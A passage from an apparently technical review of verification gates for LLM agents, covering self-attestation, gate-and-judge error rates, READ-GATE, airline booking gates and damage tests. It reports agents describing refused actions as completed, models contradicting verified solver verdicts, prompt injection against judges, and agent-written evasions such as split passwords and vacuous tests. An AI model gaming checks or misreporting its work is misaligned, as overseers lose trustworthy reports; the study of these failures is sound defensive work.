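In self-attestation, the thing to be checked is present and the criterion is sound, but the subject being checked supplies the value. Bhardwaj and colleagues write such a check as Q(f(s)), where s is the subject, f extracts a property of s, and Q is the criterion. If s can determine what f returns whether or not s has the property, then some subject without the property passes. To prove this, let the subject make f return a value that Q accepts. This flaw is hard to notice because the code looks the same whether or not s controls f.

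They report three cases from separate parts of their own system:

- **An empty explanation.** Every passing verdict had to include a reason. To test whether the reason was empty, the program called a function that belonged to the reason itself. A specially made empty reason returned the text "looks-fine" and got through.
- **A permissive stand-in.** An installer had a test that ran it against a fake version of the operating system's software. The fake always reported a successful installation, while many real systems refuse that kind of installation. The test passed and the installer failed for users.
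- **A forgeable record.** The log noted which gate had made each decision, but the program obtained this information from the gate, which could give a false answer. The chain of fingerprints would then have protected a false entry.

An existence obligation would have fixed none of these three defects, because nothing was missing. The remedy is to take the value from a source the subject doesn't control. The program now tests for empty text with its own function and records the name of the gate it chose to run. The new installer test checks the order in which the installer looks for a suitable place, and the old installer fails five of the test's seven cases. Two commercial coding agents found the three defects in an audit, and Bhardwaj and colleagues reproduced each by hand. The three examples show that this kind of defect occurs in unrelated code, but not how often.

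A self-marked criterion is the plainest form of self-attestation, and the final checkout gate relies on one because the agent itself decides whether the result is "supported". The program could instead count the memory warnings in the log for the day of the failure and for an earlier healthy day, and allow "supported" only if the count was higher on the day of the failure. The agent could then no longer choose the answer, and run A would fail. This would still be only a rough test of cause, since warnings can become more frequent without causing the failure.

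### Requiring a judge as well as a gate

The error rate of a model judge is usually unknown, but Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a result that holds for any judge, however bad. Let α be the false-accept rate, the share of flawed work that passes, and β the false-refusal rate, the share of correct work that does not. If work must pass both a gate G and a judge J, then

α(G and J) ≤ α(G)

β(G and J) ≥ β(G)

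Adding the judge can't let more flawed work through, because anything that passes both the gate and the judge has passed the gate. Correct work that the gate rejects stays rejected, and the judge may reject more. If a pass from either were enough, adding the judge could let more flawed work through but couldn't cause more correct work to be rejected, and a weak judge would become a way around the gate. Their software therefore allows the two to be combined only by requiring both.

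Suppose a gate passes 80% of flawed work and 98% of correct work, and a judge passes 20% of flawed work and 90% of correct work, with errors independent of the gate's. If work must pass both, 16% of flawed work and about 88% of correct work get through. If the judge instead accepts everything the gate accepts, the false-accept rate stays at 80%. The theorem guarantees that adding a judge won't raise the false-accept rate, but it doesn't guarantee a reduction.

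Bhardwaj and colleagues add that prompt injection, in which the work contains text meant to manipulate the judge, does not help an attacker get a false accept because the work must still pass the gate. This is true only in comparison with using the gate alone. In the example, the judge stops most of the flawed work, so an attacker who successfully manipulates the judge raises the false-accept rate from 16% back to 80%.

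The theorem is also limited to a fixed set of submissions, whereas a real agent responds to a refusal. Suppose the agent submits a correct diagnosis, which the gate passes but the judge wrongly refuses. The agent then rewrites the diagnosis and introduces an error, and both the gate and the judge pass the new version. With the gate alone, the run would have ended with the correct diagnosis. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, argues more generally that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, error rates measured on fixed examples may not predict how the system behaves. A designer who adds a judge therefore needs to measure complete runs as well as single verdicts.

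### What a pass is worth

How much a pass should raise confidence depends on the share of work that is correct before the check, the share of correct work that passes, and the share of flawed work that passes. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 pieces of work are correct, and the gate passes 98% of correct work.

| | Gate passes 80% of flawed work | Gate passes 10% of flawed work |
|---|---|---|
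| Correct work that passes | 588 | 588 |
| Flawed work that passes | 320 | 40 |
| Share of passing work that is correct | 65% | 94% |

A pass from the lax gate raises the chance that the work is correct from 60% to only 65%. If the gate passed all of the correct work instead of 98%, the figure would still be 65%. Nearly all of the difference between the columns comes from the false-accept rate, so a designer who never measures that rate can't tell which column applies.

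The next calculation concerns several gates in series. Hu (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes Graph Harness, a design for running an agent's steps as a fixed graph, with no implementation so far. Hu gives each step *v* a validation reliability p_v and assumes that validation errors are independent. If every step passes, then

P(all outputs correct) ≥ p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

With five gates and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting at each, the bound is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

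The bound holds only if 5% is the chance that an accepted output is wrong. Hu calls 1 − p_v the probability of a false positive, which a reader could easily take to mean the false-accept rate, the share of flawed outputs that pass. That rate differs from the chance that an accepted output is wrong, as the table shows. Suppose a gate has a false-accept rate of 5% and passes 98% of correct work. If 60% of the outputs reaching each gate are correct, about 97% of accepted outputs are correct, and the chance that five independent steps are all correct is 85%. If only 30% are correct, these figures fall to 89% and 57%, and the five-step figure is well below the supposed minimum of 77%.

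Hu also writes that p_v is close to one for checks of form, so the bound holds trivially. That is reasonable if "correct" means only that the output has the required form. If "correct" means that the content is right, p_v is about 65% for the lax gate in the table, and the chance that five independent steps with such gates are all right is only 11%.

In the earlier example of retries, a gate wrongly passes 5% of flawed submissions, and an agent that can't do the task submits three different flawed versions. If the agent submits ten instead, and the gate's errors are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

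Retries do the most harm when there are some tasks the agent can't do. Suppose it always does correct work on 60% of tasks and always does flawed work on the rest, and the gate passes 98% of correct and 5% of flawed submissions. With one attempt per task, 97% of the accepted work is correct. With up to ten attempts, the figure falls to 79%, because flawed work on each task the agent can't do has up to ten chances to pass. Retries would not lower the figure if the agent had the same chance of success on every attempt at every task. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that Hu's design gives each step a number of retries but leaves that number out of the formula for correctness.

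### Why independence fails

An agent that reads why its attempts were refused may get better at passing the gate without getting better at the task. If each refusal raised the chance of a false accept by one percentage point, from 5% on the first attempt to 14% on the tenth, the probability of at least one false accept in ten attempts would be about 63%, compared with 40% if the chance stayed at 5%. Bhardwaj and colleagues expect an effect like this but have not measured it.

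Later steps in a series also depend on earlier ones, because they build on what the earlier gates let through. Hu expects a mistake that gets through a gate to be exposed when a later step fails on the bad input. That can happen, but in Afoud and Wu's chain of lookups, one lookup returned the wrong navigator, which led to another wrong answer of the right type, and the checks passed both. Gates written by the same author may also miss the same kinds of mistakes.

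Shared errors do not always make a series of gates less reliable. If each of five accepted outputs has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is between 75% and 95%, however the errors are related. It is 75% if no two errors ever occur in the same run, and 95% if they always occur together. Assuming independence gives 77%, near the bottom of this range, so the assumption is fairly harmless for a few good gates. For twenty gates it gives 36%, while the worst case is zero.

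Shared errors do real damage when several gates check the same piece of work. Two independent gates that each pass 5% of flawed work would together pass 0.25%. If both miss the same flaws, they pass 5%, and the second gate adds nothing. The separation that Bhardwaj and colleagues require does not prevent this, since it only keeps the worker from altering the gate. A model may overlook a case in its analysis and also write a gate that doesn't check for that case. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own related work, in which two instances of one model handled successive parts of a task. Both failed in 90% of the tasks where either failed. Switching to a different model weakened this correlation, but switching only the vendor did not. These figures compare two workers, so they suggest a risk for gates but don't measure it.

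### What a program can decide

A check of form gives the same verdict on any two pieces of work with the same form, so if one is right and the other wrong, its verdict on one of them must be wrong. Such pairs are easy to make. Run A's incorrect report on the checkout failure names a cause, gives it the result "supported" and cites a real log entry. A correct report has the same fields but cites an entry about the connection limit. To tell them apart, a program needs a fact about the service that the report's form does not provide. A check of form can't establish relevance either, because a real but irrelevant log entry has the same form as a relevant one.

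According to Ray, a deterministic gate that acts before each irreversible action can enforce a rule without blocking any permitted action only if two conditions hold. Every breach must become definite at some point in the sequence of actions, and the gate must be able to recognise that point from the history and facts available to it. A daily limit on transfers to one recipient meets both conditions, because the gate can add up the amounts. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation fails the first, because the confirmation may always come later. A stage gate can avoid this problem by setting a deadline, for example by requiring the confirmation before the agent leaves the stage.

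Ray's rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce. A program can check the recipient against a list, but whether a message contains personal information depends on its meaning. Ray assigns that decision to a fallible judge, so enforcement is no longer certain. Missing fewer violations generally means blocking more legitimate messages, and the information a rule uses limits how good this trade-off can be. Deciding whether a log entry supports a diagnosis is the same type of problem.

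Some questions of content do have mechanical answers:

- **Formal proofs.** A proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules. It can't confirm that the formal statement captures what the user wanted to know.
- **Arithmetic.** A program can repeat a calculation and compare the results. This settles whether the accounts add up but leaves open whether the transactions took place.
- **Executable tests.** Running code shows how it behaves on the inputs tried. The verdict is only as good as the tests, and a test suite can itself be vacuous.

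A language model can misreport an answer even after it has been proved. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) examines language models connected to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together. When they can't, the solver produces a refutation and a separate checker confirms it. Under neutral conditions, the final answer was always correct for all four models when the checker's verdict replaced the model's own. Without that replacement, a Llama model contradicted the verified verdict at a rate of 0.62 and a Qwen model at 0.23. A model that still writes the explanation can also misreport the confirmed verdict there. A gate on the proof therefore needs to pass the checker's verdict directly to the user.

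Bhardwaj and colleagues are optimistic about how much else a program can determine. Their gate for a "measurable" objective requires a numerical target, a unit and a deadline in date format. Their gate for "readable" prose requires an average of at most 25 words per sentence. They once considered four kinds of evasion impossible to check mechanically, but later found a check for each. One was pinning a software dependency to a version that had never existed, which a program can detect by checking a list of released versions. They argue that a gate can catch an evasion without determining the author's intention if the evasion leaves a trace.

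This is a good reason to try a mechanical check before ruling one out. But the check for measurable objectives would accept a pointless target, and short sentences can still be nonsense. The list of versions works better because it provides an outside fact that is directly relevant to the claim.

For the checkout failure, an experiment could supply such a fact. A program could run a copy of the service with the same traffic, confirm that the errors appear, restore the connection limit to 100 and check whether the errors stop. If they did, and restarting the copy without changing the limit did not stop them, this would be strong evidence for the diagnosis, and the program would not have to interpret the agent's report. The experiment requires a copy that behaves like the real service and a cause that the program can safely reverse, and many investigations have neither.

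## Experiments that force an agent to complete a step

Huang and colleagues compared agents with and without StateGate on a single task. Three other experiments from 2026 compared agents with and without a gate over hundreds or thousands of runs each. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) reports the largest. Its gate, READ-GATE, stops an agent from answering a question until it has read a source.

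### How READ-GATE works

Roh and Han used multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage. In one, the agent has to find the locations of two roller coasters, Steel Venom and Wicked Twister, to determine which is farther north. The questions come from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three public datasets built around Wikipedia-style text.

The agent has two tools. Search returns an identifier and a short snippet for each of five passages, and read returns the full text of one passage. A run lasts at most ten turns. Without a gate, the agent can search and then answer from the snippets alone.

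READ-GATE adds one rule, under which the program rejects any answer the agent submits before reading a passage and tells the agent to read a promising one first. This is an enforced gate with a witness criterion, because the program that runs the tools counts the reads. Reading any one passage is enough to pass, and the gate does not examine the answer.

Roh and Han ran 1,000 questions from each collection under four conditions, for a total of 12,000 runs. The conditions were gpt-4o-mini, gpt-5-mini at minimal reasoning effort, gpt-5-mini at medium effort, and gpt-5-mini at minimal effort with the gate. Both are small OpenAI models, and the effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. A model judge compared each answer with the reference answer. When a Google model rejudged 450 of the answers, its verdicts differed on only 17.

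### Gains at minimal effort and losses at medium effort

At minimal effort, the agent often answered without reading anything. The table shows how it did on those questions with and without a forced read, and how accuracy changed across all 1,000 questions.

| Question set | Questions answered without reading | Correct on these, no gate | Correct on these, forced to read | Correct on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
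| HotpotQA | 215 | 58.1% | 73.0% | 79.6% → 82.8% (+3.2) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 261 | 42.1% | 62.1% | 64.4% → 69.7% (+5.3) |
| MuSiQue | 617 | 22.5% | 37.4% | 34.2% → 43.6% (+9.4) |

Each of these gains is very unlikely to be due to chance. For MuSiQue, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.2 to 11.6 points. The overall gain almost exactly equals the share of questions on which the agent skipped reading, multiplied by the improvement on those questions. On MuSiQue that is 61.7% of 14.9 points, or 9.2 points. So the gate helped most on MuSiQue because the agent skipped reading most often there, not because each forced read helped more.

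Many of the answers that agents gave without reading were guesses. Roh and Han examined 980 wrong answers of this kind from the conditions without a gate, and 58.5% of them named something that appeared nowhere in the search results. But on HotpotQA, the agent answered 125 of the 215 questions correctly before it read anything, so more than half of the answers that the gate is meant to refuse were right. Like run B in the checkout example, those runs skipped a required step and still reached the right conclusion.

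Forced reading also left many errors in place. On MuSiQue, the agent still got 63% of the questions for which it had previously read nothing wrong. One probable reason is that the gate requires only one read and the agent did little more. Its average rose from 0.35 to 1.00 reads per question, although these questions usually need evidence from several passages.

At medium effort, the gate did not improve accuracy in Roh and Han's test of 100 questions from each set. It stayed at 95% on HotpotQA, fell from 90% to 83% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and fell from 74% to 70% on MuSiQue, though the MuSiQue drop could be chance. At this setting the agent rarely erred because it had read too little, so the gate had little to correct, and the forced reads used up turns. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of runs that hit the ten-turn limit rose from 15% to 35%. The gate turned eight correct answers into failures,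 and all eight runs reached the limit with no answer or only a partial one.

Some of this damage comes from the turn limit rather than from reading itself. If the gate refuses an agent's answer on its ninth turn, the agent has too few turns left to read and answer again. A designer who adds a gate to an agent with a turn limit probably needs to raise the limit too.

### Whether an instruction or the text alone would do

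The original prompt required the agent to read before answering unless a snippet contained the exact answer. Roh and Han removed this exception and forbade any answer before a successful read, but added no gate to enforce the rule. Answers given without reading fell from 21.8% to 12.4% on HotpotQA, from 26.4% to 20.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and from 65.5% to 48.1% on MuSiQue. READ-GATE reduced them to 0.3%, 0.3% and 3.8%, respectively.

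Accuracy under the stricter prompt did not change on HotpotQA, fell by 2.8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and rose by 3.2 points on MuSiQue. The agent still skipped many reads despite the explicit instruction, and the fall on 2WikiMultiHopQA shows that skipping fewer reads does not guarantee better answers.

Another control tests whether the gate helps only because it gives the model more text. When the agent tried to answer without reading, the program added the full text of the top search result to the conversation as if the user had sent it, without the agent having to request it. Compared with no gate, accuracy changed by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and +3.9 on MuSiQue. READ-GATE did much better on all three.

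Part of this gap comes from the form of the message. The agent answered the roller coaster question correctly after reading a passage, but when it received the same text as a user message, it thanked the user for the extra context and asked whether to reconsider. On HotpotQA, the agent got 53 questions right with the gate and wrong with the added text, and in 21 of them it gave this kind of conversational reply.

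To remove this problem, Roh and Han ran 500 MuSiQue questions with the text presented as the result of a read that the agent had never requested. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points, compared with 4.4 for the user message and 8.2 for the gate. They suggest that the agent makes better use of a passage when it has committed to reading it, though they don't regard this as established. A simpler possible explanation for the gate's three-point lead is that it lets the agent pick a more suitable passage. The added text was always the top search result, whereas agents that had to read chose the top result only half the time.

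### Errors before reading and errors after reading

Roh and Han sort wrong answers by what the agent had read. A "discipline failure" is a wrong answer from an agent that inspected too little evidence. This covers cases where the agent read nothing, its answer appears only in a snippet, or its reading covers less than 80% of the names in the question. A "post-gold-read failure" is a wrong answer from an agent that had read at least one passage that annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. Only HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA have the annotations needed for this label.

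They report the gate's effect on each kind of error as an odds ratio. The odds of an error are its probability divided by the probability of no error, and an odds ratio of 1 means the gate made no difference. The ratio for discipline failures was 0.38 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.41), so the gate cut their odds by 62%. The ratio for errors after reading was 1.46, so the gate appears to have made the agent reason worse.

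Errors after reading appear to rise under the gate because of how failures are classified. Suppose the right answer is Graz, and the agent guesses Vienna without reading, which counts as a discipline failure. With the gate, the agent reads a supporting passage, misunderstands it and answers Vienna again. The same wrong answer now counts as an error after reading, although the agent does no worse than before. Roh and Han found 106 questions whose label for errors after reading changed under the gate. In all of them, the label was added because the agent had gone from no reads to at least one.

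To remove this effect, they compared only the 1,863 questions on which the agent read something both with and without the gate. The odds ratio for errors after reading was 1.00, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.19. So the gate changed whether the agent read, but on questions where the agent read either way, the gate had no measurable effect on later errors.

The skip rates above imply that the agent without the gate read something on 782, 736 and 345 questions, a total of 1,863, which is also the number of matched questions. The matched questions are therefore the ones on which the agent read without being forced to, so the gate would usually have had nothing to reject. The ratio of 1.00 confirms that the gate leaves such runs alone, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent uses a passage it was forced to read.

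The gate gave the agent evidence to reason from, but the accuracy figures don't suggest that it improved the agent's reasoning. After a forced read, the agent answered 73%, 62% and 37% of the formerly unread questions correctly. On the questions where it read without prompting, the overall figures imply that it was right about 85%, 72% and 53% of the time. The unread questions may have been harder, so the difference doesn't show that forced reading is worse than voluntary reading.

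More reasoning effort had a wider effect. Moving gpt-5-mini from minimal to medium effort, without a gate, reduced both discipline failures (odds ratio 0.22) and errors after reading (0.51). Over the full 1,000 questions per set, the model scored 90.8%, 88.8% and 67.1% at medium effort, far above its scores at minimal effort with the gate. But extra reasoning does not always lead to more reading. When Roh and Han gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a 1,024-token thinking budget, unread answers increased by 5.7, 24.8 and 42.6 percentage points on the three sets, and accuracy fell on all three.

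READ-GATE also misses agents that read something but not enough. Across the conditions without a gate, 43% of the discipline failures came from runs with at least one read. Roh and Han tried stricter gates that also checked whether the answer appeared only in a snippet, or whether the reading covered the names in the question. In samples of 100 questions, the versions that checked coverage intervened more than twice per question, and accuracy stayed within three points of the simple gate. This is weak evidence that stricter structural checks add many refusals without adding many correct answers.

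### How far the READ-GATE result extends

READ-GATE is useful only if the search returns relevant passages. On the two annotated sets, 94% of the forced reads were of passages that supported the correct answer. If a search returned mostly irrelevant passages, an agent could pass the gate just as easily and learn nothing from the read. The agent investigating the checkout failure has this problem, because its logs contain far more irrelevant lines than useful ones.

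The main results also come from small models answering encyclopaedia questions in English. Roh and Han ran smaller tests with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, using 200 questions per condition. Only one of seven conditions showed a clear gain, of 6.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter model on MuSiQue. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same model had a discipline failure on 78% of questions but gained only 1.5 points, well within chance. A gate has more chances to help when a model often skips the step, but the model must also be able to use what it reads.

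### Gates on changes to airline bookings

While READ-GATE makes the agent take a step it left out, the gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* mostly block steps it should not take. The experiment uses the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation, it gets no error and may report success. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool returned an error.

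With four gates in place, gpt-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% across five runs of each of 50 tasks. A repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%. Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, and the success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The rate on the other 24 tasks rose by five points, which could be chance.

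Some of the four gates contributed much more than others. An audit compared every blocked change with the benchmark's solution and counted a block as correct if that solution did not include the change. A separate test removed one gate at a time from a larger set of five.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Effect of removal on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket must qualify for cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
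| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance rules | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| The number of passengers must stay the same | 9 | 9 | +4 |

*Reason Less, Verify More* credits nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The gate's perfect record supports this, as does one task in which the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates solved that task in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them solved it in at most one of 16. But removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points, which is surprisingly little if the gate produced most of a 12-point gain. The paper doesn't report confidence intervals for the removal results, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

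The rule about reading a record first is the closest of the four to READ-GATE, and there is no sign that it helped. Twenty of its 90 blocks stopped a change that is part of the correct solution. Those blocks may still have been right about the procedure, because the agent had not opened the record, but the audit covered only whether the change was correct. The cancellation gate could do better because it checks the database facts that determine whether a cancellation is allowed, which is close to checking whether the cancellation is right.

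An agent blocked by a gate still has to find a permitted action. On one task, the gates blocked the agent repeatedly and all five runs failed. With the stronger gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% without gates to 71.6% with them, but the uncertainty interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and three tasks got worse after gates fired. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the software itself refuses forbidden requests, gates brought no gain (40 of 64 runs succeeded without them and 37 with them).

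The experiment has no condition in which a prompt stresses the same rules, so it can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the information in the refusal messages. The researchers also tested the gates on the same tasks they had used to write them.

### Showing, directing and enforcing

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) separated enforcement from information by giving agents the same kind of task record in weaker and stronger forms. The agent manages an invented purchasing project. The plan lists the steps, their dependencies, and the rule that each step happens only once. Over 44 turns, a simulated user requests steps out of order, cancels one, and mentions finished ones again. To carry out a step, the agent writes the step's code and the current work order number, so a program can score every action exactly. A run succeeds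 only if the agent makes no mistakes.

There are four conditions:

- **Transcript.** The agent has the plan and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist.** Each message also carries an accurate list of which steps are done, blocked or cancelled.
- **Directive.** Each relevant message carries an instruction, such as that a step is already done and the agent should not repeat it.
- **Enforcement.** The agent gets the directive, and the program refuses to record a step that is blocked, cancelled or already done.

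In the enforcement condition, a language model turns the plan into a record of steps and works out which step each request refers to. Ordinary code then makes the final decision. Because it relies on a model, the condition is not a pure gate in this report's sense.

The table gives the share of successful runs on 15-step projects, with 128 runs per cell.

| Agent | Transcript | Checklist | Directive | Enforcement |
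|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, without reasoning | 32% | 36% | 75% | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 50% | 59% | 87% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 63% | 88% | 95% | 93% |

The agent often made errors that an accurate checklist plainly warned against. In one run, it had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the certificate again under a new order number. The agent acknowledged that the checklist marked the step as done, then booked the certificate a second time.

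Directives helped to the extent that the agent followed them. Qwen3.6-35B followed 85.4% of the instructions not to carry out a step, Qwen3-235B followed 94.8%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro followed all 180. Because each run contains five or six such instructions, Qwen3-235B followed every one in only 83% of its runs. With reasoning turned on, its obedience rose to 97.0%, and enforcement no longer had a measurable advantage over directives.

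The high scores under enforcement are weak evidence about the agent. The gate and the scoring apply the same rules, so the score mainly measures whether the gate's record is right. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a program with no memory, which tries to carry out every request, would succeed in 99% of runs behind the same gate. Their strict scoring also counts a step as carried out if the agent cites the step's code while declining to do it. Under a more lenient rule, the gap between directives and enforcement for Qwen3-235B on these projects shrinks from 11 points to 6 and is no longer significant.

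An agent may still tell the user that it completed an action the program refused. Qwen3.6-35B's replies described 70 of 86 refused actions as if they had been completed, because the agent learned of each refusal only on the next turn. When the program reported the refusal immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, the replies described none of 89 refused actions that way.

### Errors that come from the gate's own record

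A gate can block a step but can't make the agent carry one out, so most of the errors that remained under enforcement were omissions. Zhang and colleagues traced the causes of all 68 omissions in 1,280 runs with Qwen3-235B. In 35 of them, the gate's record wrongly marked a step as blocked because the model that compiled the record had left out a completion code, kept a cancelled step as a prerequisite, or invented a dependency. In 21 of these 35 cases, the agent attempted the right action and the gate blocked it. The agent caused the other 33 omissions by declining a permitted step or writing the wrong code or number.

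Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the record in batches of 64 runs to see how much depends on it. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per run, to 41% with about two, and to 6% with 6.5. All 12 runs in which the only corruption was a false "done" mark failed. The gate usually had nothing to refuse in these runs, because it reported the step as already done and the agent accepted that.

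Small errors in matching requests to steps had a similar effect. After another model reworded the user's requests, the gate's matching component still identified the right step about 98% of the time, but success fell from 100% to 78% under enforcement and from 92% to 58% under directives. The component repeatedly matched a request for "the major equipment acquisition" to a neighbouring step. Agents with only the transcript or the checklist did not do measurably worse with the new wording, so the gate's wrong matches had replaced interpretations that the agent would have got right.

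Agents can also satisfy the record by completing steps the user did not request. In a version with real tools, when Qwen3.6-35B was asked for a step whose prerequisites were incomplete, it carried out the prerequisites without asking and then did the requested step. The gate allowed each action because the order was now correct. Success was 88% both with the gate and with directives alone. A stricter gate that also refused any step the user had not requested reached 96%, though with 50 runs per condition this gain could be due to chance.

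Enforcement did harm when the gate had to rely on a judgement. PM-Bench simulates a week in which the agent must act when a cue appears, such as an event in passing text or a certain time. A language model decided which tasks were due, and the program refused all others. With Qwen3.6-35B, this model recognised only 37% of the due tasks. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of them correct. The agent's score, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms, fell to 0.55, compared with 0.63 for the plain transcript and 0.72 for a displayed record. All these runs repeat one scenario, so the exact figures may not carry over to others.

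### What determines the size of the gain

Zhang and colleagues also tested enforcement on the airline tasks, using rules that a language model compiled from the policy, and included a comparison that *Reason Less, Verify More* lacks. Enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. When the program displayed what the rules implied but blocked nothing, success reached 52%. When it refused a forbidden change once and allowed it on a second attempt, success reached 49%. These three results are too close to rank. The number of forbidden changes that went through differed more clearly: 26 with no rules, 4 with the display, 8 with the single refusal, and none under enforcement. Much of the improvement in task success may therefore come from telling the agent about the rules, while enforcement guarantees that no forbidden change goes through.

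In all three experiments, gates suppressed the errors they checked for, but other errors persisted. With READ-GATE, agents rarely answered without reading, but they still misread passages or stopped after reading one. The airline gates stopped the forbidden changes they covered, but agents still booked the wrong flights or entered the wrong passenger details when making changes the policy allows. The project gate prevented repeated and cancelled steps but could not prevent omissions.

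How much this helps depends first on how often the agent makes the error. *Reason Less, Verify More* expresses the relation as

overall gain ≈ share of runs in which the gate acts × gain in those runs

The table applies it across the experiments. For READ-GATE, the share is the proportion of questions answered without reading. For the four airline gates, it is the proportion of runs with a refusal. For Zhang and colleagues' rules, it is the proportion of ungated runs that contained a forbidden change.

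| Gate and agent | Share of runs affected | Gain in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| READ-GATE, gpt-5-mini, HotpotQA | 22% | 3.2 |
| READ-GATE, gpt-5-mini, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26% | 5.3 |
| READ-GATE, gpt-5-mini, MuSiQue | 62% | 9.4 |
| Four airline gates, gpt-4o-mini | 33% | 12.4 |
| Four airline gates, gpt-5.2 | 17% | 10.4 |
| Compiled airline rules, Qwen3-235B | 24% | 15.0 |
| Compiled airline rules, Qwen3.6-35B | 3.5% | 2.5 (could be chance) |

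Qwen3.6-35B gained little from the airline rules because it rarely broke them. The much larger Qwen3-235B broke them in about a quarter of its runs, so model size does not explain why Qwen3.6-35B broke them so rarely.

The second factor matters as much. READ-GATE rescued roughly 15 to 20 of every 100 runs that it affected, while the airline gates rescued about 40 to 60, apart from the uncertain last row. The airline gates block forbidden changes to bookings, which almost always make the task fail. READ-GATE makes the agent read, but an agent may answer correctly without reading or still answer wrongly after it. A compulsory step therefore helps most when skipping it usually makes the task fail and completing it is usually enough to succeed.

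A designer can estimate the first factor before building anything by counting how often the agent skips the step in existing traces. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues planned to test the airline gate on a fourth agent, Qwen3.5-9B, only if at least 15% of its runs contained a violation that the gate could catch. They found 3% and did not run the test. Even if the gate had rescued every affected run, it could have raised success by only about 3 percentage points.

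## Tests with deliberately damaged work

Submitting deliberately damaged work to a gate can reveal which flawed work it lets through. Comparing runs with and without the gate measures only how much the gate helps. Software engineers call this method of planting faults mutation testing. They put small faults in a program and measure what fraction its tests detect (*Test vs Mutant*, 2026). For agents, the damaged item is often a contract, a set of accounts or a clinical note, and the gate takes the place of the tests.

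### Who decides that an item is defective

A damage test has four steps:

1. Start with work that meets the requirement and passes the gate.
2. Choose an edit and decide, before making it, whether it will ruin the work or leave it sound.
3. Make the edit and submit the result.
4. Count the ruined items that pass (false accepts) and the sound items that the gate blocks (false refusals).

The decision in step 2 must not depend on how the gate responds. Suppose a tester plants ten faults and the gate passes four of them. If the tester decides that those four were harmless and drops them, the false-accept rate falls from 4 out of 10 to 0 out of 6. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that a tester who discards every fault the gate misses always gets a rate of zero, however bad the gate is.

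Some edits are harmless, and *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) lists them among the known limits of mutation testing. In one of the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a model changed an invoice quantity from 50 to 50.0 and labelled the invoice defective. The gate correctly passed it because the two numbers are equal. To decide whether an edit is harmless, the tester has to check the item against the requirement, whether the gate accepted or refused it.

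A gate's author tends to plant the faults they had in mind when they wrote the gate, so catching those faults proves little. In *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026), the researchers made seven damaged copies of a valid result, each breaking a requirement that one of their checks covered. The checks caught all seven, which confirms that each check can reject a faulty result but doesn't measure how many unforeseen faults would get through.

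*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a project in which agents designed cryptographic hardware and wrote faults to test their own gates. According to the paper, catching all of those faults shows only that each gate can reject faulty work. When the researchers planted faults that no agent had chosen, the gates for one component caught 48% of them. Adding two tests raised this to 74%.

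Gate authors may also be better at foreseeing false accepts than false refusals. Before building their damage tests, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six gate defects by hand. The gates' documentation described three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false refusals. In one of those refusals, a gate rejected a list of software dependencies because of spacing that the format allows. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a good reason to include harmless edits in the test.

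### Two kinds of damage

Bhardwaj and colleagues have a catalogue of 69 tasks, each with its own gate. They tested the gates with mechanical edits and with edits written by models.

The mechanical edits empty a file or replace its contents with blank space or filler text. A program applies them without consulting the gate. An automatic test enforces this by scanning the program's source code and failing if it imports a gate, reads a gate's code, treats a task differently because of its name, or runs another program. The authors acknowledge that this can't stop them from remembering how their own gates work when they choose the edits.

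A mechanical edit changes one file at a time, so it can't break a requirement about how two files relate, such as that every program module has a test. For the other kind of damage, five coding agents each saw a task's stated purpose and a finished piece of work, but not the gate. Their job was to satisfy the wording of the requirement while defeating its purpose. Some of their edits were:

- keeping the heading of a required contract clause but negating the obligation under it
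- splitting a password across two pieces of text so that a search for secrets would miss it
- writing a test that imports nothing and checks nothing
- deleting an item that broke a rule instead of correcting it

These edits exposed 16 gate defects. Four were in the task about modules and their tests, which the mechanical edits could not cover.

The catalogue contains 69 tasks, and the mechanical edits cover 57 of them. The paper lists 11 exclusions, mostly tasks that needed extra software or depended on a relation between files, so one of the 12 missing tasks is unexplained. The models' edits cover only 10 tasks.

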